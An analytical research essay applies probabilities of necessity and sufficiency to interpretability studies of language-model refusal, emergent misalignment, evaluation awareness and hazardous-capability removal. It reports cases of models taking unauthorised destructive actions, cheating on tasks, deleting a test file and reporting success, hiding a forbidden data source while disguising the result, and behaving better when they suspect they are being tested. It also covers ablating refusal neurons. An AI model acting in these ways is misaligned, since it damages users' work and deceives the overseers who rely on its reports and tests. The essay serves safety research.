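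The models' different starting margins probably explain part of this. Subtracting 7.69 from Ultravox's margin of 13.12 leaves it well above zero, so the model would still tend to open with a refusal. The same subtraction takes Qwen2.5-Omni just below zero. Foo and Lee caution that the margins before ablation and the changes come from separate runs, so the subtraction is only suggestive. It also can't explain why Voxtral, whose margin should end up lowest, produced fewer harmful answers than Qwen2.5-Omni.

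The first token was least reliable for the ablated outputs, where it mattered most. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin agreed with a judgment of the full response for 97% of outputs with a margin more than 3 from zero, but for only 70% of the ablated outputs, most of which were close to zero. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found a similar gap for knowledge abstention. Strong steering made every wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only 30% ended as refusals.

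The size of the margin change also depended on the comparison prompts. Foo and Lee's harmful requests were phrased naturally, but most of their benign ones came from templates, so the direction may partly represent phrasing. When they recomputed the direction with naturally phrased benign prompts, the margin change for Qwen2.5-Omni shrank from −7.10 to −1.79.

### Fifty neurons and a logit gap

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) identified 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, out of about 350,000, that strongly affect how the model opens a refusal. Their main measure is a logit gap, the average logit of tokens that open refusals minus the average logit of tokens that open compliant answers. Ablating the 50 neurons reduced this gap by 64% on 16 harmful prompts, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

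The 64% drop in the average gap doesn't determine PN, which is the share of refusals that disappear. A gap that shrinks by 64% is still positive, so if it fell from 10 to 3.6 on every prompt, the model would still favour a refusal every time and PN would be 0. If the gap vanished on 64% of the prompts and stayed at 10 on the rest, the average drop would be the same, but PN would be 0.64.

In Liu and colleagues' results, the gap is only loosely connected to whether a model refuses. In a test that also generated replies, ablating 50 neurons reduced the gap by 49% in Qwen3-4B and 47% in Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen stopped refusing 12 of the 14 prompts it had refused, a PN of 0.86 (interval 0.57 to 0.98), but Llama stopped refusing only 5 of 12, a PN of 0.42 (0.15 to 0.72). Ablating 1,000 neurons in Llama raised its PN to 1, but about half of its outputs were then degraded, so some of those refusals may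 have disappeared because the model could no longer write properly.

The 0.86 estimate should be read cautiously because the replies were at most 60 tokens long and the prompts were among those Liu and colleagues had used to find the neurons. They also sorted full responses to 520 other harmful prompts into formulaic refusals, warnings, unclear replies and harmful compliance. On 296 of these prompts, ablation replaced a formulaic refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, so PNS for a formulaic refusal is at least 0.57. Only three responses complied with the request, and all three included disclaimers. If the behaviour is instead defined as avoiding a harmful answer, PNS is at most 3/520, or about 0.006, and the upper end of its interval is no higher than 0.02.

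Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the form a refusal takes, not whether the model refuses, and the two PNS values support this conclusion. The test with 14 refusals probably counted many warnings as compliance. Someone who saw only the 0.86 would think that 50 neurons kept the model from giving harmful answers.

The same neurons sometimes *prevent* a formulaic refusal. On 17 prompts about suicide, ablating them turned seven unclear replies into refusals. The share of these prompts on which the neurons prevent a refusal is therefore at least 0.41 (interval 0.18 to 0.67), so monotonicity fails for this set. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the neurons soften the model's phrasing, and that a partly separate set handles refusals about suicide.

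To test sufficiency, they copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on six benign ones, and the model refused all six. The estimate of PS is therefore 1, but with only six trials, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 0.61. A true rate of 0.61 would still produce six refusals in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Raising the limit to 0.95 would take 59 refusals on 59 benign prompts.

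## Deception, evaluation awareness and harmful capability

Refusal is an easy case for these probabilities because a model refuses or answers in a single reply, and researchers can test it with hundreds of short prompts. By contrast, a destructive action may happen once in a long coding session, deception comes in degrees, and a dangerous capability may appear only when someone knows how to bring it out. Published experiments on these behaviours sometimes contain enough data to calculate the probability of necessity (PN), sufficiency (PS), or necessity and sufficiency (PNS), but seldom all three.

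### Destructive actions

Anthropic searched internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, for hard-to-reverse actions that the user had not authorised. Examples include deleting files without being asked, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database when the user only wanted a diagnosis. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview continue from there while they steered it with various vectors.

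Some of the vectors represent emotions, and the researchers computed them from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel those emotions. Others represent personality traits. Adding vectors for pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more common. Adding vectors for frustration or paranoia made them less common, and so did adding "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical".

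Anthropic suggests that these vectors work by changing how often the model deliberates. Vectors that increased destructive actions also made the model less likely to write out its thinking before acting, and vectors that reduced destructive actions had the opposite effect. A direct test would make the model think first in every continuation and steer it as before. If the explanation is right, most of the effect on destructive actions should disappear.

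The same pattern appeared without steering. Pleasant-emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless replies in similar transcripts. But the model stopped to think in the harmless replies used for this comparison. If pleasant emotions simply occur alongside less thinking, this difference would appear even if they had no influence on the model's actions.

Negative emotions can accompany cheating as well as restraint. In other tests, Anthropic found that activity linked to desperation built up as the model repeatedly failed a task, then dropped when the model cheated. To estimate the PN of desperation for cheating, a researcher would have to suppress that activity in runs where the model cheated and measure the fraction in which it no longer did.

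Anthropic plots the rate of destructive actions with a vector added minus the rate with it subtracted. If "present" means added and "absent" means subtracted, this difference is a lower bound on PNS. It doesn't give PN or PS, because ordinary runs neither add nor subtract the vector.

The design could also give separate bounds for each shortened transcript, because a researcher can run each one hundreds of times under each setting and measure its pair of rates. The table shows three transcripts with invented rates of destructive action.

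| Transcript | Vector added | Vector subtracted | PNS | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Changing a database | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.45 |
| Overwriting a branch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 |
| Average of the three | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| From the average rates only | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.38 |

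The average rates alone are consistent with a vector that never prevents a destructive action. The separate rates rule that out and show which transcript is responsible. This matters for features that can shift behavior in either direction, as the "unsafe and risky code" unit did in the credential search.

When a study starts from transcripts of real destructive actions, the share of resampled continuations that are harmless after a feature is suppressed can also be mistaken for PN. Suppose that share is 70%, but the unsteered model repeats the destructive action in only 40% of continuations. Then 60% would have been harmless anyway. With harmful rates of 0.40 without suppression and 0.30 with it on a single transcript, PN could be anything from 0.25 to 1. It is 0.70 if the steered and unsteered continuations are independent random draws. Anyone who reports 0.70 should also give the unsteered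 rate.

Anthropic used a similar design to study training. It took transcripts in which the finished model had misbehaved, cut them before the misbehaviour, and compared how the finished model and the pretrained model it was built on continued them. The finished model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. This comparison treats all the training after pretraining as a single cause. Selecting transcripts in which the finished model had already misbehaved probably inflates its rates relative to the pretrained model's, so the two decreases are more convincing than the two increases.

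### Persona features

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They named this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for features that cause it. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units and ranked the units by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice. By steering with the top 1,000, they narrowed these down to ten that increased misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the fine-tuned ones.

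The most effective unit, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain.

Wang and colleagues' outcome suits PNS because it is binary. A grader scores each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and a 4 or 5 counts as misaligned. If the original model never gives a misaligned answer on the 44 test prompts, the misalignment rate under steering equals the PNS, however the random draws in the steered and unsteered runs are related.

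The researchers replace incoherent answers with new samples, so the reported score can be higher than PNS. Suppose steering makes 10% of answers incoherent and half of the others misaligned. The reported score would be 50%, but only 45% of all answers would be both coherent and misaligned, so PNS would be 0.45.

The kind of misalignment the grader checks for also matters. Steering with the toxic persona unit increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a unit for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Each unit could therefore have a high PNS for one kind of misbehaviour and a PNS near zero for another.

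In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight models and published rates that are easy to convert. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table shows the unit that worked best in each model. The unsteered figure is the highest rate among the three versions that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on good advice.

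| Model | Unit | Unsteered | Steered | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 0% | 62.1% | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 0.4% | 35.0% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 0.4% | 24.6% | 0.24 to 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 0.4% | 16.3% | 0.16 |

If we count the unit as absent whenever it has its natural value in these well-behaved models, nearly every case starts with the unit absent and an acceptable answer, so PS is almost equal to PNS.

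The steered rates are probably somewhat too high, because Vetter and colleagues tested 25 to 39 units per model and chose the strength that gave the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. But luck can't explain most of the effect, because when they steered three of the models with 50 random units each, drawn from the same pool that fine-tuning had shifted most, the best rates averaged 0.2% or less.

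Eight questions is also a very small sample. The 240 answers from Gemma 3 would give an interval of about 0.56 to 0.68 for new answers to the *same* questions, but they provide little evidence about other questions.

To test necessity, Vetter and colleagues steered the misaligned models back towards good behaviour by subtracting a harmful unit or adding one that fine-tuning had suppressed. The last column gives a lower bound on the share of misaligned answers that the edit stopped. All four rows are for models fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

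| Model | Edit | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Share stopped, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Subtract "megalomaniacal declarations" | 27.5% | about 1% | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Add "polite uncertainty markers" | 27.5% | 1.3% | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Add "assistant role-claims" | 22.9% | 1.7% | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Add "safety consent warning" | 20.7% | 2.5% | 0.88 |

The 0.96 may overstate the megalomania unit's PN, because it compares the unit's natural value with a value pushed in the opposite direction. Subtracting a fixed amount at every token does more than remove the activation that was there. Making Gemma politely uncertain stopped almost as many misaligned answers, so a large drop doesn't show that the model had been relying on the unit. Setting the unit to zero would be a fairer test. An answer that becomes incoherent also stops counting as misaligned,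 so the incoherence rates should be reported with these figures.

Subtracting the unit that produces misalignment most effectively does not always stop it. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the first table's top unit failed to restore good behaviour across the three kinds of bad advice. These two units resemble the refusal directions with a PS of 1 and a PN near 0, since either unit can produce misalignment but evidently isn't necessary for it in the misaligned models.

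A persona feature can also become more active without any visible misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model they had trained to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored zero on the main test, but it had become more deceptive in other ways. The feature is therefore useful as a warning sign partly because it can become more active before the behaviour appears. Its value as a warning depends on correlation, so a low PN or PS would not reduce it.

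### Features that are active during deception

In one of several deceptive episodes that Anthropic describes, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. The model submitted the answer without disclosing this. It also widened the stated margin of error to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight". Units linked to avoiding suspicion and to strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

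A record of which units were active can't show what the model would have done without them, so it doesn't give the probability of necessity (PN). To find out, the researcher could cut the transcript just before the model chose the margin of error and resample with the manipulation units ablated. If the model still disguised the result, the units might only be responding to the deception, not causing it.

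Even deciding whether the feature was present can be hard. In another episode, the model was told not to modify test files, but it deleted one and reported success without mentioning the deletion. When Anthropic translated the model's activations into text, the translations repeatedly mentioned how a grader would react. The sparse autoencoder, however, showed no unit for awareness of a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the translations and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a unit. The episode is among the cases that PN counts if the translations are used to detect the feature, but not if the autoencoder is. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected what the model did.

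### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Anthropic did intervene on evaluation awareness, using three vectors built from pairs of prompts. One vector contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents whose behaviour changes under observation with agents whose behaviour stays the same. As controls, the researchers made vectors from pairs unrelated to testing or observation, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They subtracted each vector during automated audits, at about the highest strength that didn't produce strange outputs.

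Subtracting the awareness vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Cooperation with harmful system prompts and unprompted deception increased less, and there was little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. The random vectors had smaller effects or none that Anthropic could distinguish from chance. This is good evidence that awareness somewhat improved the audit results. Even with the vectors subtracted, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

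The published results are average scores on a scale, though, and PNS isn't defined for an average score. Suppose the average deception score over 100 transcripts rises by 0.1 points. Ten transcripts might have gone from 1 to 2, or two might have gone from 1 to 6. If a score of 5 or more counts as deception, awareness was preventing deception in no transcripts in the first case and in two in the second.

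Anthropic reports that no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even after steering. The model therefore avoided a score of 5 or more whether the awareness vectors were intact or subtracted. If serious deception means a score of 5 or more, the PNS of awareness for avoiding it is zero in these audits. At a threshold of 2, the PNS could be well above zero. The zero result also applies only to the amount of suppression the model could tolerate, which may have left some awareness in place.

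Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, provide an example in which the averages give a range. They steered open-weight models towards a direction for being evaluated, and a judge scored how much test awareness each output showed, from 0 (none) to 3 (adapting its behaviour strategically). For Olmo3-7B, 96.8% of unsteered outputs scored 0 and the average was about 0.04. The most effective steering raised the average by about 0.7, to about 0.74, which many different sets of scores would produce.

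| What counts as showing awareness | Unsteered rate | Possible steered rate | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 1 or more | 3.2% | 25% to 74% | 0.21 to 0.74 |
| A score of 2 or more | 0.2% | 0 to 37% | 0 to 0.37 |
| A score of 3 | 0.2% | 0 to 25% | 0 to 0.25 |

At the two higher thresholds, the average doesn't even show that steering had an effect. Publishing the share of steered outputs at each score, as Heidari and colleagues did for the unsteered ones, would narrow all three ranges. Awareness is also the outcome in their experiment, and a direction that makes a model talk about being tested may not change how it behaves.

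The figure that cheema discusses has a different problem. A judge connected awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. That connection is a causal claim, but the judge based it on reading a single run. Nobody reran the transcript without the awareness to see whether the choice changed, so 43% is neither a PN nor a PNS.

cheema describes the ideal as "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. For a yes-or-no behaviour, this requires both PNS and the share prevented to be zero. An average effect of zero isn't enough.

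### Telling the model that it is being tested

Changing the prompt is simpler than changing activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, and the earlier Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%.

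Here the cause is the missing line and the behaviour is cheating. For Fable 5.2, PNS is between 0.27 and 0.34, and the line would have stopped at least 79% of the cheating. For Fable 5.1, PNS is between 0.04 and 0.47, and the line would have stopped between 7% and 82% of the cheating. The small average effect for Fable 5.1 might mean that the line rarely changes whether a run cheats, or that it stops many runs from cheating and causes nearly as many others to cheat.

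These probabilities measure the effect of a sentence in the prompt, not the effect of the model's internal awareness. The sentence might work by making the model suspect a test, or it might remind the model to behave. To distinguish these, a researcher could keep the sentence and hold the awareness feature at the value it has without the sentence. If cheating returned to 34%, the sentence would be reducing cheating through awareness.

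peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single environment. But they fit another of peralice's observations. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments built as traps, yet it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. Some of its apparent honesty may therefore depend on recognising a trap.

### When almost every case is aware

Estimating PS requires cases in which the cause is naturally absent, and such cases are becoming scarce for evaluation awareness. In one test from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

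If awareness is the cause and safe behaviour is the outcome, as in the earlier comparison of audits and coding use, PS applies only to runs that are both unaware and unsafe. If 4% of runs are unaware and 5% of those are unsafe, that is two runs in 1,000. Estimating PS to within 0.05 takes up to 385 of these runs, so the researcher would need up to about 192,500 runs in total.

For many purposes, such as deciding whether to trust the test, PS is less urgent than how often the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test. We could estimate this single experimental rate directly by suppressing awareness in all the runs, provided the suppression works and does nothing else. PS is useful for a more practical question about deployment, which is whether making a model believe it is being watched would prevent the misbehaviour that now occurs.

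The 96% also depends on what counts as awareness. A model that raises the possibility of a test and then dismisses it might behave as if the situation were real. A stricter definition would move some of these runs into the unaware group and make PS easier to estimate.

If researchers identify awareness from a model's written reasoning, they may also miss cases in which the model doesn't write it down. Misclassifying those runs would bias both PN and PS. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

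### Capability is about the best attempt

Unlike all the claims above, a claim that a model lacks a harmful capability means that *no* reasonable way of asking will get it to succeed at the dangerous task. If s(e) is the model's success rate when a tester uses method e, the model's capability is the largest s(e) over all the methods available to a determined user. A PNS is instead an average over prompts for one fixed method.

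In a hypothetical example, a developer ablates a feature that the model uses for one class of technical tasks. On each task, the intact model succeeds in 60% of single attempts and the ablated model in 2%.

| How the tester asks | Intact model | Feature ablated | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| 100 attempts per task, one success is enough | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
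| One attempt, after brief fine-tuning on related text | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| 100 attempts, after the same fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the top row, the feature has a PN of at least 0.97, but a developer would be wrong to announce that ablating it removes the capability. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13. A user who makes 100 attempts at each task and can recognise a correct answer will therefore get one on 87% of the tasks. After a little fine-tuning, the ablation makes no difference to such a user.

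PNS can still describe a capability if the researcher includes the search for a good method in the outcome. Each task is then one case, and the behaviour occurs if at least one method from a stated list succeeds within a stated budget. The bottom row is a PNS of this kind. It covers only the listed methods, so a method that nobody thought of could still bring the capability back.

Refusals can also hide a capability. If a model refuses to answer hazardous questions, ablating the features that hold the relevant knowledge doesn't visibly change its output, so those features have a PNS of zero for a harmful answer. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, without safeguards, for some of its analyses of catastrophic risk. A test of whether an ablation removes dangerous knowledge should use a model like this.

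An experiment in the same system card shows how much results can depend on the prompt. Anthropic instructed models to take a particular action only 1% of the time, since a model that could misbehave that rarely might get through testing unnoticed. Mythos Preview never took the action in 4,000 samples under the basic instructions, nor when the coding task varied between samples or the prompt hinted at a strategy. It took the action twice when the prompt included a random identifier, and 18 times (0.45%) when it was given a strategy already known to work.

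Under the basic instructions, a feature has a PNS of zero for this behaviour if ablating it leaves the count at zero. This includes any feature that the model relies on when it has a good strategy. Averaging the five settings would give a success rate of 0.1%, which doesn't match the rate in any of them. The difficulty also seems to come partly from the model's inclinations. With the random identifier, the model found a valid method, but when that method called for the rare action, the model often switched to a method that didn't.

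### Removing knowledge and testing whether it returns

A developer who wants a model without some hazardous knowledge has several options. Ablating features while the model runs is the easiest, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the ablation. Localised training is meant to confine the knowledge to a known part of the network, which the developer then deletes. Data filtering removes the relevant documents before training.

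An ordinary exam can't distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has it but doesn't express it. A relearning test tries to do this by fine-tuning both the treated model and a model that never had the knowledge on a small amount of related material, then comparing how quickly they improve. If the treated model improves much faster, it probably still had the knowledge. For PNS, the outcome to report is success after a stated amount of relearning.

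Emergent misalignment shows why a behavioral test isn't enough, because a model can almost stop giving misaligned answers while keeping part of what it learned from harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers, and the same number of steps on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. The two repaired models therefore scored nearly the same on the main test. But after further training, the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and the activation of its toxic persona unit had not returned to its original level.

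The form of the relearning material also affects the result. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on web documents that strongly activated the persona units. For Gemma 3, documents that kept their human-written content produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. With fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, and fewer than 10% of answers were incoherent. A relearning test that used only the web documents would have made this material seem nearly harmless.

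Vetter and colleagues propose selecting pre-training data to complement later repairs, but they lacked the computing budget to retrain a model with such documents filtered out or added. Calculating a probability for data filtering would require both models. The filter would be the cause, each task would be a case, and the outcome would be the best result a tester could get from each model after the same effort to restore the knowledge.
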